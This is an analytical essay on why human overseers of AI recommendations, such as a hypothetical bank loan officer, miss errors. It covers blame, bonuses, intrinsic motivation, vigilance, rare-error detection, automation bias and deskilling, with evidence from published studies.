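If she is blamed equally for both mistakes, the threshold is 50%, the same as when she is paid for beating the AI alone. Suppose instead that she would pay £50 to avoid the blame for a wrong override, but only £10 to avoid the blame for following bad advice. She will then override only if she is more than 83% sure that the system is wrong.

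Unequal blame also weakens her reason to check the file. If the system is wrong in 1% of cases and a careful check finds 80% of errors, a check saves her 8p worth of blame on average. If it takes 10p worth of effort, she won't read the file. If the bank doubled the blame for both mistakes, a check would be worth 16p to her and she would read it. But she would still need to be 83% sure the system was wrong before overriding it, so she would let through a recommendation she thought was 80% likely to be wrong.

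How much blame she can expect also depends on which mistakes come to light.

| The system recommends | The officer | If her decision is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing | Refuses | Nobody learns that the applicant would have repaid |
| Refusing | Lends | The borrower defaults, and the decision was hers alone |
| Lending | Lends | The borrower defaults, but she can point to the system |
| Lending | Refuses | Nobody learns that the applicant would have repaid |

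A bank officer who fears blame has a strong reason to let the system's refusals stand, but no such reason to accept its approvals, because refusing is the safest choice whatever the system recommends. She might therefore override the system often, but nearly always to refuse. The bank could check for this by counting overrides of refusals and approvals separately.

Judges who see a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial have similar reasons for caution. The public may hear about a crime committed by someone the judge released, but cannot know whether someone in jail would have committed one. A judge who releases a defendant with a low score can cite the score if the release goes badly. If judges release more people with low scores, they may be trying to protect themselves from blame, or they may have learned something from the score. To distinguish these explanations,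 researchers need cases in which judges saw the same score but only some judges also received an official recommendation to release.

The argument assumes that "the system recommended it" works as a defence, and the evidence on that is mixed. MIT IDE's *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) reports that AI input diffuses users' perceived responsibility for racial bias, which supports the assumption. But *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* (2022) concludes that outside observers, such as managers, may overestimate how much a user contributed and hold her responsible for a bad outcome even when she was right to trust the system. An officer who expects this blame has less to gain by deferring to the system.

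Equal blame would not necessarily produce good decisions either. According to the same article, users of a system far more capable than they are may correctly feel that they contribute little, and may then intervene more than they should. The article suggests showing users and observers how much the user contributes to the result.

### The moral crumple zone

In 2019, Madeleine Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how a person can take the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, whereas in a moral crumple zone the person protects the system. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) summarises Elish's concern that a potentially faulty AI system can stay in place because a human has taken on the accountability. It also cites Ben Green's argument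 that human oversight of government algorithms tends to legitimise the algorithms and shield vendors and agencies, without fixing the fundamental flaws.

Chiodo and colleagues describe how much control a person has by treating the AI system as a program that pauses at certain points to consult a human. A consultation is a "real query" only if the program could produce different outputs depending on the answer. Stopping the program does not count as a different output.

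In what they call trivial monitoring, there are no real queries, so the person can stop the process but cannot otherwise change the result. In an endpoint action, the program makes one real query and the person's answer is the final output. In an involved interaction, the person and the program go back and forth, and the person's answers can change the result at several points. In their example of a route planner, a driver might only be able to take or ignore a single route, might choose from several, or might answer questions about the trip that lead the planner to suggest a train instead.

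This gives the bank a useful first question to ask before it blames anyone. If the officer could only block loans that the system had approved, she cannot sensibly answer for loans it failed to approve. But a real query guarantees only that her answer could affect the outcome, not that she had what she needed to give a good one. Cigna's doctors could presumably have refused to sign a denial, but they had no realistic chance to find out which denials to refuse.

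The checking model shows the effect of missing authority or time. Suppose the officer would pay £50 to avoid the blame for a missed error. At a 1% error rate, a check that finds 80% of errors is worth 40p to her. If her manager reverses half of her overrides and still blames her for the outcome, the check is worth 20p. If he reverses all of them, it is worth nothing, however severe the blame. The check is also worth nothing if she cannot see the applicant's accounts, because it then finds no errors. If a quota leaves her too little time, neither blame nor a bonus can make up for it.

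Blame can still change what she does in these conditions, but not in ways that help applicants. She has a reason to object to everything if the manager excuses her whenever she has recorded an objection, and a reason to refuse if nobody can trace a wrongful refusal. Objecting and refusing then protect her, but neither makes it easier to tell good recommendations from bad ones.

The system's design can also make an overseer worse at a job she is still accountable for. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, describes its author's research on AI assistance that gives direct answers instead of supporting deliberation. People relied on it more over time, and when it later gave them wrong guidance, they were less able to detect even obvious errors. A manager investigating one of those errors would see that the overseer had missed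 something obvious, and might not ask how months of working with the system had affected her.

If the bank then dismisses the officer, her replacement will have the same system and queue, and will probably miss the same errors. To prevent that, the bank would have to make other people answerable as well. It can ask the manager who set the quota why he allowed ninety seconds per file, and the team that chose the system what it knew about irregular incomes. Unlike the officer, they have the authority to change the quota and the system.

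## Intrinsic motivation and how rewards change it

Some overseers check carefully even though nobody pays them extra for it and nobody would notice if they didn't. The loan officer may enjoy making sense of messy accounts, or may believe that every applicant deserves a proper reading. A bank with officers like this could spend much less on bonuses, as long as neither the job nor the bonuses weaken these motives.

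### Three needs and the job of checking

The leading theory of intrinsic motivation is self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed. According to the theory, people are more likely to do a task for its own sake when it meets their needs for autonomy (the sense of acting by their own choice), competence (the sense of being good at what they do), and relatedness (the sense of connection to other people).

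A small study of grading suggests that checking an AI system's outputs can frustrate all of these needs. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked twelve students and researchers in computer science and psychology to oversee an AI system that had marked 82 answers to university test questions. All twelve had graded before but had hardly ever used AI for it. They had 20 minutes, a sample solution and the marked answers on paper. Afterwards they discussed the task in groups of three and designed an interface to improve it.

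The participants could check whichever answers they liked, in whatever way they liked. But many were unsure whether they were supposed to grade or to oversee, and what they were responsible for. Faas and colleagues think this uncertainty weakened their sense of control. The loan officer usually has less freedom, because her files arrive in a fixed order with a recommendation already on the screen. If the bank let her choose which files to examine closely, it would also have to tell her which choices were hers to make.

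Their sense of competence suffered too. Every group began by regrading the answers and comparing the result with the AI's marks, but 15 seconds per answer was far too little time for that. Some participants said they felt useless, bored or tired. They wanted to know how the AI had arrived at its marks and what their own corrections had achieved. Loan officers can also go for years without learning whether their refusals were right.

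Clear instructions may help people feel competent, although they also reduce autonomy. In Laux and colleagues' annotation experiment, annotators given full rules rated their instructions about 30% more helpful than those given the vague standard did, and reported trouble with 22% fewer images.

People who oversee AI also have little contact with others in their work. Faas and colleagues' participants wanted to compare strange answers with other graders, and one group designed a "Board of Shame" for the funniest ones. Some wanted the AI to behave like a colleague, and one already felt less lonely because the AI shared responsibility for the marks. Treating the AI as a colleague may make the job more pleasant, but it is a worrying way to meet the need for company. In Skitka's flight simulator, the students who felt most able to off-load responsibility onto the automated aid also tended to make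 the most errors.

Faas and colleagues recorded what participants said about the task and what they designed, but did not report what share of errors they caught. Their study is evidence that overseeing an AI system can be demoralising, but it does not show whether the bored participants missed more errors than the interested ones.

### Enjoyment, duty and concern for the applicant

Strictly, intrinsic motivation covers only interest and enjoyment. An officer may also check without extra pay because she sees it as her professional duty or worries about what happens to the applicant. Self-determination theory arranges motives on a scale from external to internal, as Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford note in *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (2014). A duty she has made her own belongs near the internal end, even if she finds the work dull.

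An officer who enjoys her work may still check the wrong files. Some of the graders proposed checking the answers that were easiest or most fun to check, but there is no reason to expect the AI's errors to be concentrated in those answers. An officer who reads whatever interests her could love her job and catch few of the AI's errors. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, she would be well motivated but lack fitting intentions, because she isn't trying to reduce the risk.

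Concern for the people affected is closer to what an employer wants, but it can be one-sided. One grader, hoping to save students from failing, looked for correct points that the AI had missed, and enjoyed the work more than the rest of the group. This grader saw little harm in undeserved points because they "do not hurt the student". Another grader concentrated on answers with full marks because that seemed efficient, but felt bad about lowering the marks. A loan officer who sympathises with applicants might similarly check the system's refusals closely and let its approvals through. Fear of blame would instead push her towards refusing.

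An officer who checks out of concern also has less reason to check as errors become rarer, but a sense of duty need not weaken in the same way. If she believes she owes each applicant a proper reading, she has done her duty whether or not she finds an error.

But people can also feel a duty to do an impossible task. The graders in one group felt that students were entitled to have a human assess their tests, and some participants were willing to finish the work in their free time or at weekends. Regrading everything is conscientious, but it defeats the purpose of using the AI system. An officer who feels this way about 280 files a day will either work late or stop believing that she can do the job properly.

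### How a bonus could make an officer check less

An officer who enjoys checking needs a smaller bonus, as long as the bonus does not reduce her enjoyment. When an external incentive reduces intrinsic motivation, the effect is called crowding out. Self-determination theory attributes crowding out to a loss of autonomy. Employers offer incentives to control what people do, and an officer who feels controlled may come to see reading accounts as something she does for the money.

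Suppose the bank's system is wrong in 0.1% of cases. Checking a file carefully takes effort that the officer values at 10p, but her enjoyment of it is worth 12p to her, so she reads every file without a bonus. The table shows what reading a file is worth to her if a catch bonus leaves her enjoyment unchanged, and if it cuts her enjoyment to 4p. She reads the file only if the total is at least 10p.

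| | Enjoyment stays at 12p | Enjoyment falls to 4p |
|---|---|---|
| Before any bonus | 12p | 12p |
| £50 for each catch | 16p | 8p |
| £125 for each catch | 22p | 14p |
| After the bank withdraws the bonus | 12p | 4p |

If her enjoyment falls, the £50 bonus is worse than no bonus, because it adds 4p but takes away 8p. The £125 bonus is big enough to get her reading again, but the bank now pays for checks it used to get for free. If the bank then cancels the bonus and her enjoyment does not recover, she stops reading.

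Economists have long known of the argument that pay can crowd out intrinsic motivation. VoxEU's *How financial incentives affect performance* mentions work by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini from 2000, among others, but adds that few economic models allow for crowding out. In most models, the effects of pay and enjoyment simply add up.

### What people do when the reward stops

Psychologists often test for crowding out by giving people an enjoyable task and rewarding some of them for it. They then stop the rewards, leave everyone free to do something else, and record who continues the task. *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined the results of 128 studies of rewards and intrinsic motivation.

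People rewarded for taking part in a task carried on with it less than unrewarded people did, by 0.40 standard deviations. The difference was 0.36 for rewards for finishing the task and 0.28 for rewards for doing it well. Even at 0.28, the average rewarded person showed less interest than about 61% of unrewarded people. The differences in self-reported interest were smaller, at 0.15 for taking part and 0.17 for finishing.

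Rewards for doing well may have damaged intrinsic motivation the least because they also show people that they are competent. Positive feedback, which does this without payment, made people more likely to carry on. The bank might therefore do better to tell the officer when she has caught a real error than to remind her that each one is worth £125.

These findings were part of a bitter dispute. Judy Cameron and David Pierce concluded in 1994 that rewards did limited harm, which employers and teachers could easily prevent. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001) called that analysis seriously flawed in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*. The other side responded in *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation: The myth continues*.

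It is hard to test whether pay reduces intrinsic motivation, an effect called crowding out, partly because people who expect pay and don't get it may be disappointed rather than less interested. In *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks?*, Esteves-Sorenson and Broce (2022) reviewed more than 100 earlier tests and ran a field experiment to examine this. They paid people for an interesting activity in one session and unexpectedly withdrew the pay in the next. The results for output, productivity and quitting fitted a standard economic model better than crowding out. They also found more speculative evidence that disappointment about pay may have lowered the quality of the work.

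If a bank tries out a bonus for a month and then cancels it, the officer's catch rate could fall below its original level under either explanation, because she may have lost interest in checking or may resent the missing money. But a bonus that stays in place avoids the situation in these experiments, where the reward is withdrawn, so the bank then needs to know how well people work while the reward is still on offer.

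### Interesting work, quality and quantity

Two large meta-analyses disagreed about how financial incentives affect performance in interesting tasks. Jenkins and colleagues (1998) found that incentives improved performance, while Weibel and colleagues (2010) found that they made it slightly worse. The two estimates differed by 0.92 standard deviations. *Do Financial Incentives Help or Harm Performance in Interesting Tasks?* (Kim, Gerhart and Fang, 2022) combined the studies from both meta-analyses with others and found that incentives were associated with better performance, by 0.58 standard deviations in interesting tasks and 0.52 in uninteresting ones.

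The relationship stayed positive whether the incentives were large or small, and whether people had much autonomy or little. This is evidence against the idea that a small bonus usually does worse than none, although some people may still react like the officer whose enjoyment collapses. The result does not contradict the 1999 findings of Deci and colleagues, because someone can work harder for a bonus while it lasts and do less without one afterwards.

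Incentives helped less when researchers measured the quality of the work rather than the quantity, especially in interesting tasks. This matters for oversight because a reviewer can close more files without finding a larger share of the errors in them.

Cerasoli and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared incentives and intrinsic motivation as predictors of performance, using 183 samples of people in education, work and sport or other physical activity. The figures below are standardised regression weights, which estimate how many standard deviations performance changes when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the other stays the same.

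| Measure of performance | Intrinsic motivation | Financial incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Quantity | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Quality and quantity together | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The two predictors together accounted for about 13% of the variation in quality, and nearly all of that came from intrinsic motivation. The comparison is too weak to show that a bank should drop bonuses and instead hire people who love checking files.

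Cerasoli and colleagues took the figures for incentives from the 1998 meta-analysis, so the two columns cover different people. The figures for intrinsic motivation also come largely from correlations, and the researchers acknowledge that people may enjoy a task because they are good at it. The link between intrinsic motivation and performance was weaker for objective measures (0.26) than for subjective ratings (0.39), and a catch rate is an objective measure.

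Most participants were also unlike overseers, since about 93% of the 212,468 were in education. Two very large samples of adolescents made up three quarters of the participants in the quantity analysis. The relationship was somewhat stronger in studies of people at work (0.34) than in education (0.26), but only 42 of the samples came from work.

The same data offer mixed evidence on crowding out. Intrinsic motivation predicted performance better when people received incentives (a correlation of 0.36) than when they did not (0.27). The correlation was 0.45 when incentives were only indirectly linked to performance, as a salary is, and 0.30 when they were directly linked, as a bonus for each catch is. The 0.45 figure comes from only eight samples, and their results varied widely.

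The correlation between interest and performance can weaken without anyone losing interest. If the catch bonus gives bored officers a reason to read as carefully as interested ones, interest will no longer predict who catches the most errors. Cerasoli and colleagues did find much lower average intrinsic motivation in studies with direct incentives, but that comparison included only 13 studies. It is also unclear whether the incentives lowered motivation, because employers may use direct incentives for work that people already find dull.

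### Routine files and difficult ones

Checking long runs of ordinary loan applications is dull, so there is little enjoyment for a bonus to crowd out. Laux and colleagues point out that the earlier meta-analyses differ over interesting work but agree that pay helps in uninteresting work. The bank's main risk is rewarding speed, because incentives affect quantity more than quality.

It is harder to say how much a well-designed bonus would raise the catch rate on such files. Cerasoli and colleagues expected high-quality work to come from complex, absorbing tasks, and gave assembling boxes as an example of a task in which quantity matters. Checking ordinary files is as monotonous as assembling boxes, but the bank judges it by quality. The work in the annotation experiment was also monotonous and judged by quality, and the bonus raised accuracy only slightly.

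Difficult cases are more likely to interest a reviewer. An experienced officer who reads a self-employed applicant's accounts, for example, has to work out what the irregular income means and whether the system has interpreted it correctly. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a bonus would improve her work less, since bonuses help least with the quality of interesting work.

Money may also do little to produce insight. Chicago Booth's *Money Can Inspire Effort More Easily than Insight* describes experiments in which people sorted things into categories, and some of them could earn a bonus of up to $10. In five experiments people had to discover the sorting rule, and the bonus did not improve their performance. In a final experiment, the researchers told people the rule and asked them only to apply it, and those who could earn a bonus were faster and more accurate.

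This fits the annotation experiment, in which the bonus made a significant difference only to people with the full rules. A bank that already knows its system misjudges seasonal workers can tell its officers and pay them to look for that error. But if nobody yet knows what the system gets wrong, a bonus may make officers try harder without helping them find its errors.

Whether pay might damage this kind of work is unsettled. *Experimental examination of the incentive and sorting effects of pay-for-performance* (Kim, 2025) describes a long-standing debate over whether performance pay enhances or undermines creativity. Finding an unknown weakness in an AI system takes some creativity, but most expert review is less open-ended than the tasks in that debate.

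The same person may do both kinds of work in a day, and AI can change the balance between them. A bank officer who used to assess every application herself may now spend most of her time confirming recommendations that are obviously right. If the bank removes the ordinary files from her queue, her work will be more interesting, but no one will check those files.

### Meaningful work, volunteers and working alongside AI

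An employer may be able to make dull work feel more worthwhile without changing the work. In a 2013 study by Chandler and Kapelner, cited by Laux and colleagues, how a labelling task was described affected how meaningful online workers found it. The bank could similarly tell officers what happened to applicants whose refusals they had corrected. But the finding is about how people saw their work, and they won't necessarily catch more errors because a task feels more meaningful.

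The description also has to be true. If the bank tells an officer that her judgement protects applicants, but her manager reverses half her overrides, she will soon notice that the description is false. She would probably find the work more meaningful if he stopped reversing them.

Comparing paid workers with volunteers does not isolate the effect of pay, because volunteers choose a task partly out of interest in it. Holstein and colleagues report that Mao and colleagues found systematic differences between the two groups in motivation and in the quality of their contributions. These differences combine the effect of pay with the effect of who chose to take part, so a bank cannot infer from them what would happen if it stopped paying bonuses to its current officers.

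Holstein and colleagues cite related research on online work. Liang and colleagues found that the effect of financial rewards on effort depended on how interested people already were in the task. Patel and colleagues found that monetary rewards changed who entered crowdsourcing contests. A bonus could therefore change the bank's average catch rate without changing how any one officer works. It could raise the rate by attracting officers who are good at finding errors, or lower it by attracting people who are mainly interested in the money.

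Holstein and colleagues also cite experiments by Wu and colleagues in which working with AI often improved people's performance but could undermine their intrinsic motivation. If the same happens to overseers, an officer who already has little reason to check a reliable system may also enjoy checking it less.

It is unclear how far this applies to oversight. An overseer judges work that already exists rather than helping an AI system produce it. Wu and colleagues' finding also concerns performance on the shared task, not how many of the AI's errors people caught. An overseer could lose interest and still catch as many errors out of duty, at least for a while.

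### Redesigning the overseer's job

Work design is the study of how the content and organisation of a job affect the people who do it. Faas and colleagues used SMART, a model from this field in which good work is stimulating, lets people master it, gives them autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. They combined the model with the graders' experiences to produce twelve considerations for designing oversight interfaces, including variety, feedback, a clear role and contact with peers.

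Many of the graders' designs addressed their habit of regrading everything. Two groups left out the option to accept or reject each answer and kept only a button to finish the whole task. Another suggestion was to let people ask the AI to re-evaluate an answer instead of correcting the mark themselves. Every group wanted ways to sort or cluster the answers so they could concentrate on the most important ones. One participant wanted to start where the AI was least confident, "where they need me most".

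These features could make oversight more satisfying, but some could also lead overseers to catch fewer errors. The last column of the table lists a possible drawback of each feature for the bank.

| Feature | Why overseers might like it | How it could harm checking |
|---|---|---|
| No "accept" button for each case | They feel less pressure to redo the AI's work | The bank has no record of which files they considered |
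| Cases sorted by the AI's confidence | They spend their time where it seems most useful | They may never reach the AI's confident errors |
| A count of the people their corrections helped | They can see that their work matters | They may override more often to raise the count |
| An AI system that acts like a colleague | They feel less alone | They may trust it too much |

Faas and colleagues discuss the last of these problems. One group gave its AI a human name and appearance, and another turned it into a penguin that danced or smiled when a good answer appeared. The researchers warn that human-like features may bias overseers, make them rely too heavily on the AI or make them emotionally attached to it. The bank could meet the same need with less of that risk by having officers discuss their strangest files with colleagues once a week.

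The considerations can also conflict. Making an officer more aware of the applicants may give her work more meaning, but it can overload her if she has no time to help them. Telling her how many files she has not checked is useful feedback if her job is to check them all, but it may push her back into checking every file if she is only supposed to check a selection.

Twelve people spent 20 minutes with paper copies, which is too little evidence to decide which of these features a bank should adopt. Overseers do the job for months, and Faas and colleagues expect bad experiences to get worse over time. They call for research on how the features affect motivation and satisfaction. A bank would also need to compare how often officers catch errors and how often they wrongly override the system, because officers might prefer an interface that makes them worse at finding errors.

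Some jobs are also too monotonous for a better interface to help. Faas and colleagues suggest changing the job itself when the work requires little information and no critical thinking, for instance by combining oversight with other tasks. The bank's officers could check the system's recommendations in the morning and meet applicants in the afternoon. They would check fewer files, so the bank would have to hire more officers or leave some recommendations unchecked.

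## What motivation cannot fix

Even if the bank gives the loan officer interesting work, a fair bonus and no reason to fear blame, and she wants to catch every error, she will still miss some. Her attention may fade during a long shift, or she may overlook errors because they are rare. The system's recommendation may change how she interprets a file even when she reads it closely, and some errors may be too hard for her to recognise.

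### Attention during a long shift

People who watch for occasional events usually get worse at it over time, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* notes that they have long studied it in military jobs such as watching a radar screen. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call it one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but after more than 75 years researchers still have not settled why it happens.

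If attention declines during a long task because a limited supply runs out, motivated people should tire like anyone else. If it declines because people lose interest, a reward should help. In *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016) describe their earlier finding that continuous rewards and penalties improved overall performance but did not stop it from declining over time. This seems to favour the first explanation, but they point out that people who earn throughout a task have less left to win as it goes on, so their motivation may fall too. They then found that the prospect of a reward could lessen the decline.

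*Dissociable Effects of Reward on P300 and EEG Spectra* describes a 140-minute attention task in which people could earn money only from minutes 20 to 40 and 100 to 120. Money made them faster and more accurate in the later period, when they were tired, but not in the earlier one. When tired, they were evidently not using all the attention they had. Money did not reduce one sign of fatigue, a delay in the brain's electrical response.

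Appeals to motivation can have a similar effect. In *Inattention over time-on-task*, people who received motivating instructions still turned to other media more and performed worse over time, but less so than people with standard instructions. So a loss of motivation explains part of the decline, but part remains even when people have a reason to try. The decline may be smaller in some real jobs. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) cites research suggesting that it may not occur among professionals who read mammograms.

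### Why people miss rare errors

Even a fresh and attentive officer may miss more of a system's errors when those errors are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in artificial images of baggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers have since found this "low-prevalence effect" among newly trained airport screeners and expert readers of mammograms.

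Wolfe and Van Wert later proposed that when targets are rare, people give up searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one. Their sensitivity, *d′*, stays about the same. Giving up sooner looks like low effort, but anyone may also learn to do it after hundreds of searches that found nothing. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets that appeared on 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. Some misses in the laboratory are also slips of the finger, since letting people correct their last answer has reduced the effect of rarity.

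The effect makes rare errors harder to deal with than the bank's bonus calculations implied, because those calculations assumed a careful check finds 80% of errors, however rare.

### Paying people to find rare targets

Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, tested whether a larger reward could make up for a target's rarity. People searched for three targets, and each display contained at most one. Out of 400 displays, 140 contained the common target, 40 the less common one and 20 the rare one. Correct answers within a second earned points towards a £25 lottery. One group of 36 people earned two points for any target. Another group of 36 earned seven points for the rare target, two for the less common one and one for the common one.

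The second scheme made the rare and common targets worth the same in total, at 140 points each, so someone who cared only about points had equal reason to look for both. This group missed fewer rare targets than the first group, but still missed them more often than common ones. Hadjipanayi and colleagues do not say what share of this gap the larger reward removed, but their regression estimates suggest between a third and two fifths, measured in the log odds of a miss. Some of that reduction may have come from people taking less care over the common target, which now earned only one point.

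This estimate is rough because it compares two separate experiments, the researchers had not planned the comparison, and a chance of winning £25 is a weak incentive. Half the displays also contained some target, whereas an overseer may read hundreds of files without encountering an error.

In other experiments, pay has recovered anywhere from a modest part to all of the detection lost when targets are rare, depending on the task. Navalpakkam and colleagues, cited by Hadjipanayi and colleagues, restored people's detection of a rare target by rewarding correct answers and penalizing misses more than false alarms. Their participants had to find only one simple target, a line at a particular angle. Two other teams got results that contradict theirs.

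Kunar and colleagues tried to motivate people by means other than money. In each experiment, groups of 20 people with no medical training searched 500 images, of which 20 contained a target. In most of the experiments, the images were mammograms and the targets were cancers.

| What the researchers did | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Told people, falsely, that they missed about 40% of cancers and most people missed 20% | Fewer | More |
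| Told people, falsely, that they did worse than most on both kinds of error | No clear change | More |
| Asked people to sign a pledge to do their best, when searching for a letter | Fewer | No clear change |
| Asked people to sign the same pledge, when searching for a cancer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Stressed the medical importance of finding cancers | Fewer | No clear change |

Motivation therefore affects how many rare targets people miss. But only the pledge in the letter search made people detectably better at telling targets from other images. Giving people false feedback about their misses and emphasizing the task's medical importance mainly made them more willing to report a cancer. People who were told they were missing too many cancers missed the fewest, but they rated their motivation lowest.

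People who report errors more readily also raise more false alarms. Suppose the careful reader of 1,000 loan files became keener to catch errors but no better at recognising them. She could raise her catch rate from 75% to 90% by overriding on weaker evidence, but her false override rate would rise from 1.5% to about 6% under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory. She would catch three more errors and wrongly override about 44 more correct decisions.

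The bank could also make errors more common by planting some. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that adding known targets and giving feedback on them reduced misses, though mainly for targets of the same kind as those added.

### Radiologists who followed wrong suggestions

An AI system also gives the overseer an answer, which the people searching for tools did not have. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the ratings. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

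| Readers | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The study cannshow whether the radiologists had stopped looking at the images, because Dratsch and colleagues varied whether the suggestion was right but not what the readers stood to gain or how much time they had. A radiologist who barely glanced at an image and accepted a wrong suggestion would have given the same rating as one who studied the image, hesitated and then accepted it. The most experienced readers did better, which suggests that ability matters, but they may also have trusted the system less or taken more care. Because every image came with a suggestion, the gap between the columns combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones.

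The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the later cases, which Sánchez says is a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use. The error rate affects how much damage the errors do overall. Judging by their figures, the inexperienced readers rated about 62% of those 40 images correctly. If the suggestions had been wrong in 1% of cases and the readers had responded the same way, they would have rated about 79% correctly.

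The radiologists might have responded differently outside the experiment. A radiologist who keeps seeing wrong suggestions may grow suspicious, so a system that errs once in a hundred cases might mislead her more easily. On the other hand, no patient's health depended on these ratings, and she might take more care in a clinic. The experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead even experts, but a hospital cannot use it to predict how often its own radiologists would catch errors.

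A smaller study in the same review compared readers with and without AI. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases while the researchers tracked their eye movements. On cancers the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Their eye movements changed only when the AI's prompts were wrong, which suggests that its errors affected where they looked as well as what they concluded. But the researchers had included unusually many AI errors in the test. A reader may also search an unmarked area less because she expects the AI to have marked anything important.

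### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If a recommendation distorts the overseer's judgement, the bank could hide it until she has decided. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested this in Spain in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024). They modelled their experiments on RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see RisCanvi's assessment first and then confirm or modify it. They disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, according to a report that Agudo and colleagues cite.

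In the first experiment, 150 people read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI system also assessed each case, and its assessment of the third contradicted the statements. Half the participants gave their own judgement before they saw the AI's assessment. The others confirmed or modified the assessment before giving their own judgement. The table shows how many were right in the third case.

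| | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Decision to confirm or modify the AI's assessment | 43.2% | 34.2% |

People's judgements were much better when they made them before seeing the AI's assessment, but most of the benefit disappeared once they saw it. The remaining difference in their decisions, 43.2% against 34.2%, could easily be due to chance. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine clearer cases, had a similar result. About 31% of those who judged first made the right decision in all three cases where the AI was wrong, compared with about 30% of the others.

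Low effort is a poor explanation for these errors. In the first experiment, 49 of the 74 people who judged first were right, but only 32 were right after seeing the AI's assessment, so at least 17 gave up a correct judgement. Only ten ended up with the AI's verdict, while 32 chose "medium", which looks like a compromise between the AI's verdict and the evidence. A bonus for reading the statements more closely would not have helped people who had already understood them.

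Other experiments give more reason to try this remedy. Agudo and colleagues cite one by Green and Chen in which people made the most accurate predictions when they judged both before and after seeing an algorithm's assessment. Agudo and colleagues themselves suggest letting the person decide first, using the AI as a second opinion, and having somebody else settle any disagreement. At the bank, a second officer would then see the judgement the first officer made before the recommendation could influence her. But the first officer would have to decide every file herself, and the bank would lose much of the time it had hoped to save.

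### Telling people how often the system is wrong

Telling the officer the system's error rate costs much less. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) asked people whether two photographs, one with a digital mask covering part of the face, showed the same person. Each pair had a label, supposedly from a face recognition algorithm, that read "same person" or "different people".

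The researchers measured how much the label changed the amount of evidence people needed before they answered "same person". The shift was 0.45 standard deviations when people knew nothing about the algorithm's accuracy, 0.25 when they were told it was 95% accurate, and 0.16 when they were told it was 65% accurate. Merely mentioning that the algorithm made mistakes may have weakened its influence. However, the 0.45 figure comes from a separate study with different participants, and only the 65% group differed significantly from that study's group.

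People did not match faces any better when they heard the lower figure; their accuracy was between 67% and 70% whichever figure they heard. This is less discouraging than it sounds, because the labels were random and right only half the time, so resisting them prevented some mistakes and caused others. If a system is usually right, knowing its true error rate might help an officer decide how closely to read its recommendations, but it would not tell her which ones were wrong.

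Paying reviewers more would not make them better at recognising faces, so they may miss some errors however hard they try. In the same study, even without masks or labels, people were right about only 77% or 78% of the pairs. A modern commercial algorithm would have judged all of those pairs correctly. When such an algorithm does wrongly match two strangers, they probably look very alike, so a human reviewer would find the mistake harder to spot than anything in the experiment.

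### Losing skill through disuse

An overseer who could once spot an error may lose that ability if she stops doing the work herself. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years and becomes worse at noticing what a contract has left out. It recommends regular practice without the system, as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot. The argument is plausible, but the article offers no direct evidence that overseers have lost skill.

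Sánchez's search found only one study with such evidence. Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They looked only at procedures done without the AI. In the three months before the centres introduced it, 19 experienced doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months afterwards, they found an adenoma in 22.4% of 648 procedures, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

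Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the patients may have differed between the two periods, and there was no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI. The study also cannot show whether the doctors became worse at recognising adenomas or became used to prompts and searched less carefully without them. If their detection rate had recovered as soon as they had a good reason to take care, that would have shown they still had the skill. The study measured how well they worked without the AI and did not measure how many of the AI's errors they caught.

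### Finding out what is holding the overseer back

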